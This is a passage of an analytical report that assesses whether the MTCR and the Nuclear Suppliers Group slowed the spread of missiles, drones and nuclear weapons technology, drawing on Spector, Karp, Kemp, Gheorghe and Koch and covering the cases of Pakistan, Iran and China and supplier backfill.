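Spector concedes that outside events helped in nearly all of these cases. He argues that the MTCR had already made missile non-proliferation a shared goal and set a standard for it, so diplomats could take advantage when a government changed or a rival became less threatening. The United States, for instance, often refused to support a state's admission to the regime until the state eliminated its Category I missiles.

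One success on Spector's list is doubtful. He includes China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993, and Sidhu says it shipped both types.

Karp argues that most governments had come to accept a norm against spreading ballistic missiles, and that the MTCR helped create it. In the late 1980s, roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles. By 2012 he counted four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. He doesn't think technical obstacles explain the decline, because long-range rockets were becoming simpler and cheaper to build. Several of the countries that gave up missiles also went on developing space launchers, so they could still build large rockets.

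If Karp is right, the regime achieved more by persuading governments than by withholding parts from them. But he also writes that wars between states had become less common and large missile forces harder to justify. A government might have dropped its missile programme for those reasons alone, with little thought for a norm.

### The programmes that continued

Critics of the MTCR point to the countries that wanted missiles most. Sidhu argues that the regime did not significantly slow the programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Spector views the regime more favourably overall, but calls the growth of these five countries' missile forces its most serious setback. By 2018 all five had missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead 1,200 km, and North Korea had demonstrated one that could reach at least the western United States. According to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing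 the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the MTCR had not achieved its core purpose.

Sidhu also suspects that the controls backfired. The Indian government officially justified its missile programme partly as a way to make the country less vulnerable to embargoes. Supporters of such programmes could cite foreign restrictions when domestic support weakened. Some of the countries that learned to build missiles later became suppliers themselves. Sidhu notes that Israel, India and Pakistan carried out a series of missile tests in the first years after the MTCR was announced. These tests are weak evidence for a backlash, because a missile that flew in 1987 or 1988 must have been in development before the regime existed. The Indian justification is better evidence, but governments also tend to blame foreign restrictions for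 programmes they want anyway.

Spector lists the slowing of India's long-range rocket programme in the 1990s as a success for missile controls and the growth of its missile force as a setback. Both may be true, since a programme can be delayed and still succeed. The MTCR admitted India in 2016 without requiring it to give up its missiles.

Iran's programme offers some evidence of delay. American diplomatic cables contained allegations that Chinese-made rocket parts were still reaching Iran in 2010. A country that keeps importing a part probably finds it hard to make one of the same quality, so controls on the part still hinder it. According to Karp, the missile specialist Uzi Rubin maintains that Iran had already built enough industry at home that controls could not stop further progress. Rubin suggests that imports sped the programme up more than they determined its outcome, which would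 mean that export controls could delay the programme but were unlikely to end it on their own.

### Motives and counterfactuals

Many of the states that stopped had also lost much of their motive. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states during the 1990s, and a state that has renounced nuclear weapons has less use for a missile designed to carry them. India and Pakistan, by contrast, were still rivals. Iran wanted missiles for conventional war too, since Iraqi Scuds had hit its cities in the 1980s and it could not rely on buying combat aircraft. These results broadly fit the view that motives decided everything and export controls did nothing. They also fit a modest role for the MTCR, as Spector describes, in which it helped diplomats exploit changes that others had brought about.

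Taiwan and South Korea are more useful for telling these explanations apart, because both still faced a hostile neighbour when they accepted limits. South Korea's limits came from agreements with the United States. The first, in 1979, came eight years before the MTCR and capped range at 180 km. The later 300 km limit, which Spector counts as a success, therefore loosened the earlier one. Under pressure from Seoul as the North Korean threat grew, the United States raised the limit to 800 km in 2012 and lifted all restrictions in 2021. So pressure can restrain a state that has a strong motive to build missiles, at least for some decades. But here it came from an ally that South Korea depended on for protection, and a group of suppliers would not usually have that kind of influence.

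Some states were also rewarded for joining the MTCR, which makes it harder to credit any slowdown in the spread of missiles to refusals of supply alone. Brazil joined in 1995 after winning American technical assistance for its space launchers, and South Korea joined in 2001 after receiving assurances about its own launchers and shorter-range missiles. Karp defends such deals as the basis of the regime's growth. The NSG's record with Argentina and Brazil raises a similar problem of attribution.

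Falling demand may also explain part of the decline in trade. Joshua Pollack, an analyst whom Karp cites, found that North Korea's missile exports had fallen sharply since the early 1990s, and attributed this more to a shortage of buyers than to export controls.

A statistical study might separate these influences better than case histories can. *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox, 2017), an undergraduate research project at the University of Pennsylvania, is a step toward one. It uses data on all the ballistic missiles that countries possessed as of May 2017 to trace their spread over time, worldwide and by region. Knox concludes that the MTCR slowed the spread and kept new missile powers to relatively basic models. He also finds that some members undermined the regime and that missile transfers can stimulate the recipient's own missile development.

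The design is descriptive, and a slower spread after 1987 could equally reflect the end of the Cold War. Comparing members with non-members would not settle the question either, because several states had to give up missiles to join. Members would therefore have fewer missiles than outsiders even if membership itself changed nothing. A convincing study would need to compare states with similar enemies and industries that differed mainly in their access to foreign suppliers, and few such states exist.

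This evidence fits Alberque and Wright's view that the MTCR can delay a missile programme and raise its cost, but that a state willing to pay will probably succeed unless other governments add economic, diplomatic or security measures. Van Ham (2017), in *The MTCR at 30*, doubts that the regime causes even a delay, at least for drones and dual-use technology, because sellers outside it have supplied what members withheld. The case that the MTCR slows programmes is stronger for large ballistic missiles, whose builders long depended on a few advanced suppliers.

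### Why control was weaker for cruise missiles and drones

Cruise missiles fly like aircraft and use much of the same technology, so exporters can more easily find a legitimate civilian or military reason to sell the parts. Karp adds that leading MTCR members made cruise missiles respectable by using them widely from the 1991 Gulf War onwards. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement against the spread of ballistic missiles, does not cover cruise missiles. Sidhu suspects that the founders neglected conventionally armed cruise missiles partly because they hoped to sell them, and partly because they wrongly assumed that poorer states would find them harder to acquire.

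The 500 kg payload threshold also matters because a cruise missile can be militarily useful with a payload well below it. A government exporting such a missile doesn't have to start from a presumption of denial unless it believes the buyer wants it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Alberque and Wright count three states with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one non-state group in 2021. The 1987 figure presumably leaves out anti-ship missiles such as the French Exocet, which Argentina used against British ships in 1982. Even so, cruise missiles spread while long-range ballistic missile programmes declined over much of the same period. South Korea and Taiwan both moved from ballistic missiles to cruise missiles, which were less tightly controlled. This suggests that the controls affected which missiles they built more than whether they built any.

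Drones raise the opposite problem. A large surveillance drone can cross the Category I threshold, and the guidelines then treat it like a ballistic missile, even if it flies slowly and nobody would choose it to deliver a nuclear weapon. Israel, which is not a member, accounted for more than half of the world's drone exports in 2017, according to van Ham, and China was also selling drones that MTCR members had declined to export.

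### The American reinterpretations

For years the United States applied the presumption strictly. As late as mid-2020 it had allowed its manufacturers to sell large drones only to Australia, France and the United Kingdom, according to Kimball's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales*. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, as Category II items. Members discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, according to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* by Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state. Some members still did not agree, which blocked the proposal because the MTCR decides by consensus.

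On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own, after years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Ford argues that the change was consistent with the guidelines because they leave each decision to the exporting government. He adds that a presumption of denial is not a ban, just as the presumption of innocence does not prevent convictions. He is right about the text, but a court overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, whereas the new policy removed the presumption of denial from a whole class of drones in advance. Officials still reviewed each sale, but under the looser Category II standard.

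In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners. It kept the presumption of denial and continued to exclude production plants. The second Trump administration went further for drones. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the decision would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

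The Department of Commerce regulates civil drones under separate rules, which it has loosened more cautiously. In January 2026 it let exporters ship some longer-range civil drones to close partners without an individual licence, but not drones above the 500 kg and 300 km threshold, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). A further rule, which took effect on 13 August 2026, removed the licence requirement to most destinations for drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km, but kept missile-technology controls on longer-range drones, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*.

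Supporters of these changes argue that strict American rules didn't keep drones from spreading and shifted sales to less careful sellers. Tom Karako of CSIS points out that China does not restrict how buyers use its drones the way the United States does. He also blames the strict policy for encouraging drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel. Turkey is a weaker example than it seems, because it has belonged to the MTCR since 1997 and still became a major exporter. Either its drones fell below the threshold or it read the presumption more loosely than Washington did. The United States may therefore have lost sales to Turkey more because of how it read the guidelines than because of the guidelines themselves.

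The main objection is that other members may loosen their rules too. Alberque and Wright warned in 2021 that waivers and unilateral reinterpretations were probably the start of a wider move away from the presumption of denial. Ford had tried to contain the effect with a speed limit that excluded cruise missiles and other fast systems from the looser treatment. The comparison with fighter aircraft has no such technical limit, and some of its supporters already want to extend the looser treatment to missiles. Karako proposes a presumption of approval for close allies that would cover both missiles and help in producing them. Russia, also an MTCR member, could cite the American precedent if it wanted to relax the rules for its own customers.

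## Have nuclear controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons technology?

In the early Cold War, many people expected nuclear weapons to become common. Only ten states have acquired them, and South Africa later gave them up, according to Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Researchers disagree about why the number is so low. As with missiles, suppliers' refusals to sell are one possible reason among several. But scholars have done far more statistical work on nuclear programmes than on missile ones, and one engineer has examined whether a state needs foreign suppliers at all.

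### Iraq and the 1992 reforms

Until 1992 the NSG controlled only the items on its trigger list, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and did not insist on full-scope safeguards. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspection of its declared sites, but during the 1980s it ran a secret enrichment programme using equipment, materials and advice bought from Western firms, many of them in West Germany. The NSG did not cover ordinary industrial machines, so firms could sell them to Iraq without breaking the group's rules. Some governments required licences under their own laws, but they often granted them when the buyer named a civilian purpose.

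Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The NSG's members adopted the dual-use list the next year, so that a government would at least have to ask what such a machine was for. At the same time they began to demand full-scope safeguards, but this condition would not have blocked any sales to Iraq, which had already accepted such safeguards as an NPT member. It mainly affected states outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan. Iraq had exploited the inspectors' habit of looking only where a government invited them. Governments addressed that later in the 1990s with a new safeguards protocol for detecting covert programmes, which War on the Rocks lists with the dual-use controls among the decade's main reforms.

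*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a 2007 SIPRI report by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, describes all the known cases of nuclear proliferation as export control failures, because material or technology from foreign suppliers played a prominent part in them. This description fits Iraq, although the failure there was mostly a lack of rules. It is too harsh as a judgment of export controls in general, because a list of known cases leaves out any government that looked at the obstacles and never started a weapons program.

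Political support for the reforms soon weakened. In *Proliferation*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Sokolski (1994) complained that Americans worried about competitiveness had come to see export controls as a relic of the Cold War, and warned that relaxing them would produce future Iraqs. There have been few cases on which to test the new list. Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons since 1991, and it made its first ones with plutonium from a reactor it already had when the 1992 rules came in.

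### Building the technology at home

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues in effect that the dual-use list came too late. The article is about the gas centrifuge, which has become the usual choice of states that want to enrich uranium for weapons. Kemp studied the technical demands of the machine and the histories of countries that had run centrifuge programmes (twenty countries according to the article's abstract, 21 programmes according to an interview in MIT News' *3 Questions*). He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and used declassified American and British government studies.

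Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls could cover. He counts fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges using "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He thinks many or most of today's developing countries could arguably muster the same resources.

Kemp attributes this to industrial progress. When the United States built its non-proliferation policy in the 1950s, making such equipment required the most advanced tools available. The requirements have hardly changed since then, but ordinary manufacturing now far exceeds them. Kemp says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, before the NSG had any common control on dual-use goods.

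A state that produces what it needs domestically places no foreign orders, so denial notices and catch-all controls can't stop it. Other governments also lose a source of warning, such as the one Britain had when Pakistan tried to buy inverters. Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect by other means.

Kemp's argument gives strong reason to doubt that export controls can make enrichment impossible, but it is a weaker measure of what controls have done. The cases are all countries that had centrifuge programmes, so they leave out any country that was deterred from starting one. Several, such as Italy and Sweden, were advanced industrial economies. A programme that needed few people and little equipment may still have had foreign help, so the count of fourteen does not by itself establish that fourteen countries worked alone.

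Much of the historical evidence also comes from years when suppliers controlled few exports. Kemp argues that present policies would not have stopped those programmes either. This is easy to believe of Sweden, but for a state with a small engineering industry it is a judgement about events that never happened. Even with a working centrifuge, a state still has to run a whole enrichment plant and then build a weapon.

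Kemp accepts that managing a research and development programme remains difficult. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back mainly by their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

### What foreign help adds

Other scholars start from the observation that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop them without outside help (Carnegie 2010). *Exporting the Bomb*, by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, examines sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Such transfers took place at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, studied the much more common agreements by which states cooperate on peaceful nuclear projects, including power reactors.

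Two studies used statistics to compare states that received more nuclear help with states that received less. According to Miller's summary in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), they found that states that receive sensitive assistance, or have more peaceful cooperation agreements, are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's result, on cooperation agreements, is more worrying for suppliers because it concerns trade that the NSG allows and the NPT encourages.

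There have been only ten nuclear states and fourteen sensitive transfers, so a few cases can strongly affect any estimate of nuclear acquisition. The direction of an estimated effect therefore deserves more trust than its exact size. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek sensitive help and to sign agreements that train its engineers.

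Miller finds no comparable effect for nuclear power. States with power reactors in operation or under construction have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among states that did have a weapons programme, those with such reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors make a state more technically capable of building weapons, but argues that they also attract foreign intelligence services and give the government more to lose from sanctions, for instance when it depends on other countries for fuel. He thinks these effects roughly cancel the technical gain.

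Miller and Kroenig can both be right, because a power reactor under inspection is very different from a secret enrichment plant. Miller and Fuhrmann are harder to reconcile, although many agreements never lead to a reactor. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, argues that research on the dangers of assistance has overshadowed the role of nuclear supply in non-proliferation. The NSG's own rules also rely on supply, since a supplier can only demand full-scope safeguards from a buyer who wants what it sells.

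Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, doubts that even sensitive help does much to advance a nuclear weapons program. Buyers get plans and parts without the designers' practical knowledge, and the design may require materials or skilled workers that their country lacks. He argues that the states that most want help are often the least able to use it. Libya, for example, received equipment and plans through A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but never came close to building a bomb.

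Foreign help was therefore not enough for Libya. It is harder to establish whether the states that succeeded needed it. Gheorghe points out that every state that built nuclear weapons used more than one route. Even the United States worked with Britain and Canada, and the Soviet Union used spies, German scientists and captured facilities. By her account, eight of the ten nuclear states obtained something useful through nuclear trade. But a state that can buy a part will usually buy it, so an outsider can't infer from the purchase whether the state could have made the part itself, or how many more years that would have taken.

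### Programmes that never began

Gheorghe's own question is why so few states acquired the bomb, and this makes her study wider than Kemp's. She describes a market with buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to limit what suppliers sell. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and obtain better technology on looser terms. She illustrates the point with a formula for combinations. A buyer with access to ten suppliers, who sets four of them bidding at a time, can assemble

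C(10, 4) = 10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

different groups of bidders. With five suppliers the same formula gives only five. The arithmetic exaggerates what suppliers gain by dropping out, though, because a determined buyer needs only one willing seller.

According to the theory, great powers control this market best when one of them dominates and worst when several compete, because intense rivalry makes cooperation harder. Gheorghe compares this prediction with the number of new nuclear states in three periods, and examines how the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with India, South Korea and Romania. The average intervals in the table are calculated from her counts.

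| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in bitter rivalry | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Two, with better relations | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 24 years |

The spread of nuclear weapons clearly slowed even as more states became technically able to build them, which suggests that technical ability alone doesn't determine whether a state builds them. But it is hard to tell how much supplier controls contributed, because there are only ten cases of proliferation, and over the same years the NPT and American alliances changed and the Cold War ended. Gheorghe also sets aside the question of why states want the bomb, so a fall in demand would look much like success by the "thwarters", the states that try to block nuclear transfers.

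The dates also cast doubt on how much credit the NSG itself deserves. Its members did not meet between 1977 and 1991, yet new nuclear states appeared only half as often in her second period as in the first. Pressure from the two superpowers, with or without the group, is a more likely cause. In an ISSF review forum, the political scientist Andrew Coe draws on work with Jane Vaynman to argue that Washington and Moscow had "colluded" against the spread of the bomb to any other state.

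Gheorghe expected this cooperation to weaken as more great powers emerged. A recent dispute suggests that a single great power can weaken it too. In a 22 September letter to Congress, published by the Arms Control Association (2026), opponents of a proposed American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia say that it opens a path to American enrichment technology without the stricter inspection protocol, and that this would violate NSG standards the United States championed. The letter is advocacy, and nothing has yet been transferred under the agreement. The dispute still matters because members have followed the NSG's restraints on enrichment better than its other rules.

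*Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch, 2014) examines states that never started a weapons programme more systematically. The dissertation covers every country from 1939 and uses event history analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to make a decision at a given time if it has not already made it. Countries that never started a programme therefore count as evidence alongside those that did. The decision to start depended most on whether the state had a strategic rival in the nuclear field and whether it already had experience with reactors.

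The first factor concerns motive and the second access, so the result partly supports both sides. It also shows that export controls might have an unnoticed effect on governments that have a motive but lack the experience. The second factor has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's agreements, since a government that is considering a weapon may build a reactor first. Once a programme was running, its pace depended more on domestic institutions than on foreign threats. Governments were less likely to speed up their programmes if they had weak civilian control over the military, and more likely to do so if their nuclear agencies were more independent.

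Koch's later article *Frustration and Delay* (2019) examines what its subtitle calls the "secondary effects" of supply-side controls. The phrase fits the more modest case for these controls, which is that they delay and frustrate buyers without necessarily making them give up.

Controls may also have opposite effects on states with and without established nuclear programmes. An abstract on the website of the Rising Powers Initiative, a foreign-policy research programme, describes a study that found the non-proliferation regime discouraged states without nuclear programmes from pursuing weapons, but made states that already had programmes less likely to abandon them. The same study found that advanced civilian capability made states more likely to pursue weapons and also more likely to stop, because a state that can restart easily gives up less by stopping. The result concerns the whole regime,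 including the NPT, so it can't isolate the effect of refusing supply. If it also holds for export controls, case studies of active programmes will understate the benefit of controls, because most of that benefit is in states that never started a programme, which such studies leave out.

### Pakistan and Iran

Critics and defenders of export controls both cite Pakistan as evidence. In January 1972 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto reportedly urged a gathering of the country's nuclear scientists to produce a bomb within three years, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them*. In Koch's timeline, the government decided to speed up the programme in 1975 and again in 1977, but Pakistan did not produce weapons-grade uranium until 1983. Critics can say that Pakistan still succeeded, while defenders can say that it took eleven years instead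 of three. The defenders' comparison proves little, because Bhutto's target was an exhortation and probably never realistic.

The controls of the time were also late and patchy. Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975 with copied centrifuge plans and the contact details of nearly 100 supplier companies, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). His laboratory had working prototypes in 1978, the year Britain stopped selling inverters. The NSG adopted its dual-use list nine years after Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan's success is therefore evidence against the uncoordinated controls of the 1970s and 1980s, but much weaker evidence about the present system.

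Montgomery argues that foreign technology slowed Pakistan down. He cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani centrifuge took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown designs took two years on average. The stolen centrifuge plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Pakistan had dropped a simpler design of its own to use them. It then depended on foreign parts for a machine that its industry could not easily make.

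The comparison is striking but imperfect, because the two-year average presumably includes countries with much stronger industries than Pakistan's, and completing a design is only part of completing a programme. If Montgomery is right, export refusals could hurt Pakistan because Khan's plans had tied it to foreign suppliers, and refusals would have mattered less if it had never obtained the plans.

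Pakistan also had help from China. The Wisconsin Project's testimony, *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*, describes Chinese material and expertise as the foundation of Pakistan's weapons programme. According to the testimony, China supplied a complete weapon design in the early 1980s, as well as weapon-grade uranium. China was then outside the NSG, so the group's rules did not apply to it. Without this help, Pakistan might still have built a weapon, but later.

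Iran is a better test of the controls adopted after 1992, because much of its enrichment work took place under them. It began with a poor centrifuge design obtained through Khan's network. Iranian engineers recognized its faults but, according to Montgomery, could not test a new design until 2009. Iran was slow to manufacture its own parts. Because the network's customers used the same parts, foreign intelligence services learned what to look for. That knowledge later helped the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant, including by the Stuxnet computer virus.

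So Iran is evidence of delay, and export controls could slow its programme because it depended on imports. It is much harder to say how many of the lost years were due to refused licences. Bad plans, weak management and the sabotage also contributed, and Iran's leaders may have preferred to stay close to a bomb without building one. Kemp can point out that Iran still learned to enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

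Montgomery's 2005 article *Ringing in Proliferation* argued that Iran, Libya and North Korea were less advanced, and less determined, than many officials assumed. North Korea tested a nuclear device the following year. Montgomery now replies that the device used plutonium, so the centrifuge technology from Khan's network did not speed up the first test. His claim about the network still holds, but the test also shows that controls on one technology are of limited use when a state has another route to a bomb.

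### Motives, and what delay is worth

If Kemp is right about access, something else must explain why most of the countries in his study never built a weapon. He thinks they were content to have the ability in reserve. A state that had no serious enemy, traded with the United States and relied on its protection had little to gain from a bomb and much to lose. Montgomery makes a similar observation about countries that had enough engineers but whose weapons programmes never went beyond exploration, among them Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany. He says lack of motivation appears to have been a significant influence, though it is inherently hard to study.

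Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, mainly credits the political climate that the United States created, which encouraged would-be nuclear states to hold back. Kemp accordingly wants governments to reduce the threats that make states want nuclear weapons, and to make outcasts of leaders who seek them. Whether such a policy worked would depend on the state. Kemp says the difficult ones are those that have few ties to the rest of the world, believe a superpower is their enemy, or fear for their existence. An outside government can't easily offer them enough security to change their minds, and it may itself be the threat they fear.

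The two views are compatible because political remedies take time, which controls can provide. Levite's article also treats buying time as the key component of a non-proliferation strategy, according to the abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative. A state that keeps open the option of building nuclear weapons may never build them if its government or its neighbours change first. A speech published as New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* makes the simpler point that delay is good in itself, even if controls can't prevent proliferation forever.

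The analogy is incomplete because a patient gains from each extra year, whereas a state that is refused exports may use the time to learn to do without its suppliers, as Indian officials said their country had done with missiles. Delay is also worth less if nobody uses it to reduce the state's motive for seeking weapons. Pakistan's motive was rivalry with India, which did not ease in the years before 1983. When Pakistan slowed its programme in 1989, its leaders thought they already had enough to deter an attack. American diplomatic pressure may also have contributed, according to Koch, but by then it could only limit an arsenal.

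In Iran's case, governments used the time to negotiate limits on enrichment and to prepare for war. Both sides accepted limits in 2015, but the agreement later broke down. By March 2026, American and Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's nuclear infrastructure, according to Inkstick's *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*. Both the agreement and the strikes were possible because Iran had spent decades on enrichment without producing a known weapon.

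Kemp's position leaves some room for this argument. He says technology controls cannot hold forever, but can make matters worse for a state that already manages its research badly. He expects few such cases in the future. Governments will often not know beforehand whether a state is one of them. Libya and Pakistan bought some of the same equipment, and it took years to learn that only Pakistan could use it.

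## How do suppliers outside the regimes fill the gap?

Backfill occurs when a producer outside the regime sells what members refuse to sell. A refusal removes the members' companies from the competition, so the remaining producers can charge more. The members may therefore help create the competitor they fear. In missile technology, the main outside suppliers have been China and North Korea.

### When backfill pays

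Suppose companies in member states sell a missile component for $2 million, and a buyer would have to spend $10 million to make it at home. A producer outside the regime could make it for $4 million. That producer can't compete while the members are selling, but once they refuse, it can charge almost $10 million and earn almost $6 million on each sale.

Whether that is enough depends on how many buyers there are and what it costs to start production. If a new plant costs F, the producer charges a price p and each component costs c to make, the number of sales needed to break even is

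N = F / (p − c)

With a $30 million plant and a price of $10 million, N is 30 / (10 − 4), or 5. If the outsider's component is so poor that buyers will pay only $5 million, N rises to 30. A producer with an idle plant makes a profit on the first sale.

Backfill is therefore most likely when an outside supplier has spare capacity and its goods are about as good as the members'. Its government must also permit the sale or fail to stop it. A handful of refused buyers may be too few to support a new industry, but a large home market can support one, which matters for Chinese AI chips. The refusal still has some effect, because the buyer in this example pays up to five times the members' price.

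There is little evidence of what missile buyers paid, but Iran's oil trade illustrates the bargaining. As other countries cut their trade with Iran in early 2012, Chinese companies reportedly used their stronger position to hold out for better prices and payment terms, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015). These companies were buyers rather than suppliers, but they gained from the same lack of competition.

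Kan also gives cases that suggest where backfill fails. In 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges, which could be used to enrich uranium, through an agent in Taiwan for transfer to Iran. If a Chinese factory had made an equally good gauge, the company would have had little reason to order from Switzerland. The company was an intermediary for a regime member's product, and better licensing or customs checks can still obstruct that kind of trade.

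### China's missile pledges

China had spare capacity and needed money. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), China's leaders realised in 1979 that they could not afford their modernisation programme. The State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries to start selling surpluses, and the country entered the commercial trade in conventional arms and nuclear materials. Over the next two decades it exported missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

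The United States then spent more than ten years obtaining promises of restraint. The table is based on Kan, except for the entries on the 1998 pledge and the continued transfers after 1994, which are based on two former American officials whom Spector quotes.

| Pledge | What China promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | To abide by the MTCR, at first tentatively | Delivery of 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, November 1992 |
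| 1994 | The same, in a joint statement with the United States | Chinese firms continued to transfer missile-related technology |
| 1998 | To halt missile exports | China declined to join the MTCR but was "actively studying" membership |
| 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls | Reported shipments of missile parts to Pakistan, 2001; American sanctions, 2001; published control list, August 2002 |

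The M-11 sale was the clearest breach, because the missile exactly met the MTCR's threshold. Pakistan had ordered the missiles in 1989, before China's first pledge. The United States did not officially determine that China had delivered them until 2000, and then waived the resulting sanctions in return for China's pledge that year.

The wording of China's promises also left room for trade in parts. A 1996 State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both the MTCR's guidelines and its control list, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. The control list that China published in 2002 resembled the MTCR's and largely closed this gap on paper. Earlier that year, Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, was still urging China to stop exempting contracts signed before its 2000 pledge.

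According to Karp, the Bush administration vetoed China's 2004 application to join the MTCR, partly because it still distrusted China over the M-11s and partly because it feared that members would have to weaken their standards. He considers this a lost opportunity, since the regime had adjusted to accommodate almost every new member. The administration also had more recent grounds for distrust, since the United States had twice imposed missile sanctions on Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms company, in 2003.

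### State policy or weak enforcement

China's early arms sales were clearly state policy, because the State Council had ordered ministries to sell. The later trade in parts is harder to classify. American officials usually blame weak enforcement. According to Spector, they believe China is committed to its controls but cannot police so many exporters. An American intelligence report covering 2011 described the Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme as "primarily private". Defense Priorities' *China’s missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says* (2026) quotes Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist, as saying that Beijing has seemed nervous about such cooperation and may not have approved it.

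There is also evidence that the Chinese government knew about the firms' activities. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators in 2002 that the government condoned some of them. Chinese officials also sometimes linked restraint on missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. This suggests that the government controlled at least part of the trade, since it could hardly bargain with exports it couldn't control.

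Weak enforcement is an even less convincing explanation for the case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese dealer also known as Karl Lee. Between 2004 and 2014 the United States sanctioned him or his companies 14 times over missile supplies to Iran, and in 2014 it offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. China did not arrest him, although foreign reporters had managed to contact him. The size of China's economy may explain why officials overlook an unknown exporter, but not why they didn't act against a man the United States had named for ten years. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said of China's two-decade failure to put enough effort into the problem that "over time it becomes a choice".

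Most plausibly, China stopped selling complete large missiles as a matter of policy but tolerated much of the trade in parts. The Congressional Research Service reports that official American sources no longer accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. But in April 2026 the State Department still described entities in China as Iran's primary source of a range of goods for its ballistic missiles.

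China may also be willing to sell complete missiles that fall below the MTCR's range limit of 300 km. El Español's *Washington alerta de que entidades chinas siguen abasteciendo los programas balísticos* (2026) reports that, shortly before the recent war, Iran was close to buying Chinese anti-ship missiles with a range of about 290 km. The newspaper considers delivery unlikely in present circumstances.

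### Trade among the outsiders

Pressure on one outside supplier can create business for another. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how this may have happened in Pakistan. In 1990 the United States ended most military aid to Pakistan and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had ordered and could have adapted to carry nuclear weapons. China was by then under growing American pressure over missile exports. Pakistan evidently looked for a second supplier and obtained the Nodong missile from North Korea. Pakistan tested its own version in 1998.

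Pakistan was short of hard currency and apparently paid North Korea for the Nodong missile with uranium enrichment technology. North Korea wanted this technology because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium programme. The exchange resembles the pricing example above. Pakistan had few other sellers, so North Korea could ask for something that no responsible supplier would sell it. But the Nodong could fly at least three times as far as the M-11, so Pakistan might have wanted it even if China had faced no pressure.

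Braun and Chyba call suppliers outside the nuclear exporters' groups "second-tier", and the networks in which they trade with one another "proliferation rings". North Korea was the hub of a missile network, selling to Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen. Pakistan was the centre of a similar network for enrichment technology, much of which passed through A. Q. Khan's middlemen. The exchange between Pakistan and North Korea connected the two networks.

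Such trade lets each state specialise and buy what it lacks. Braun and Chyba infer from an American intelligence estimate that North Korea might develop enrichment in half the time other developing countries had needed. They warn that fully developed rings would make export controls irrelevant, because their members would no longer need advanced suppliers.

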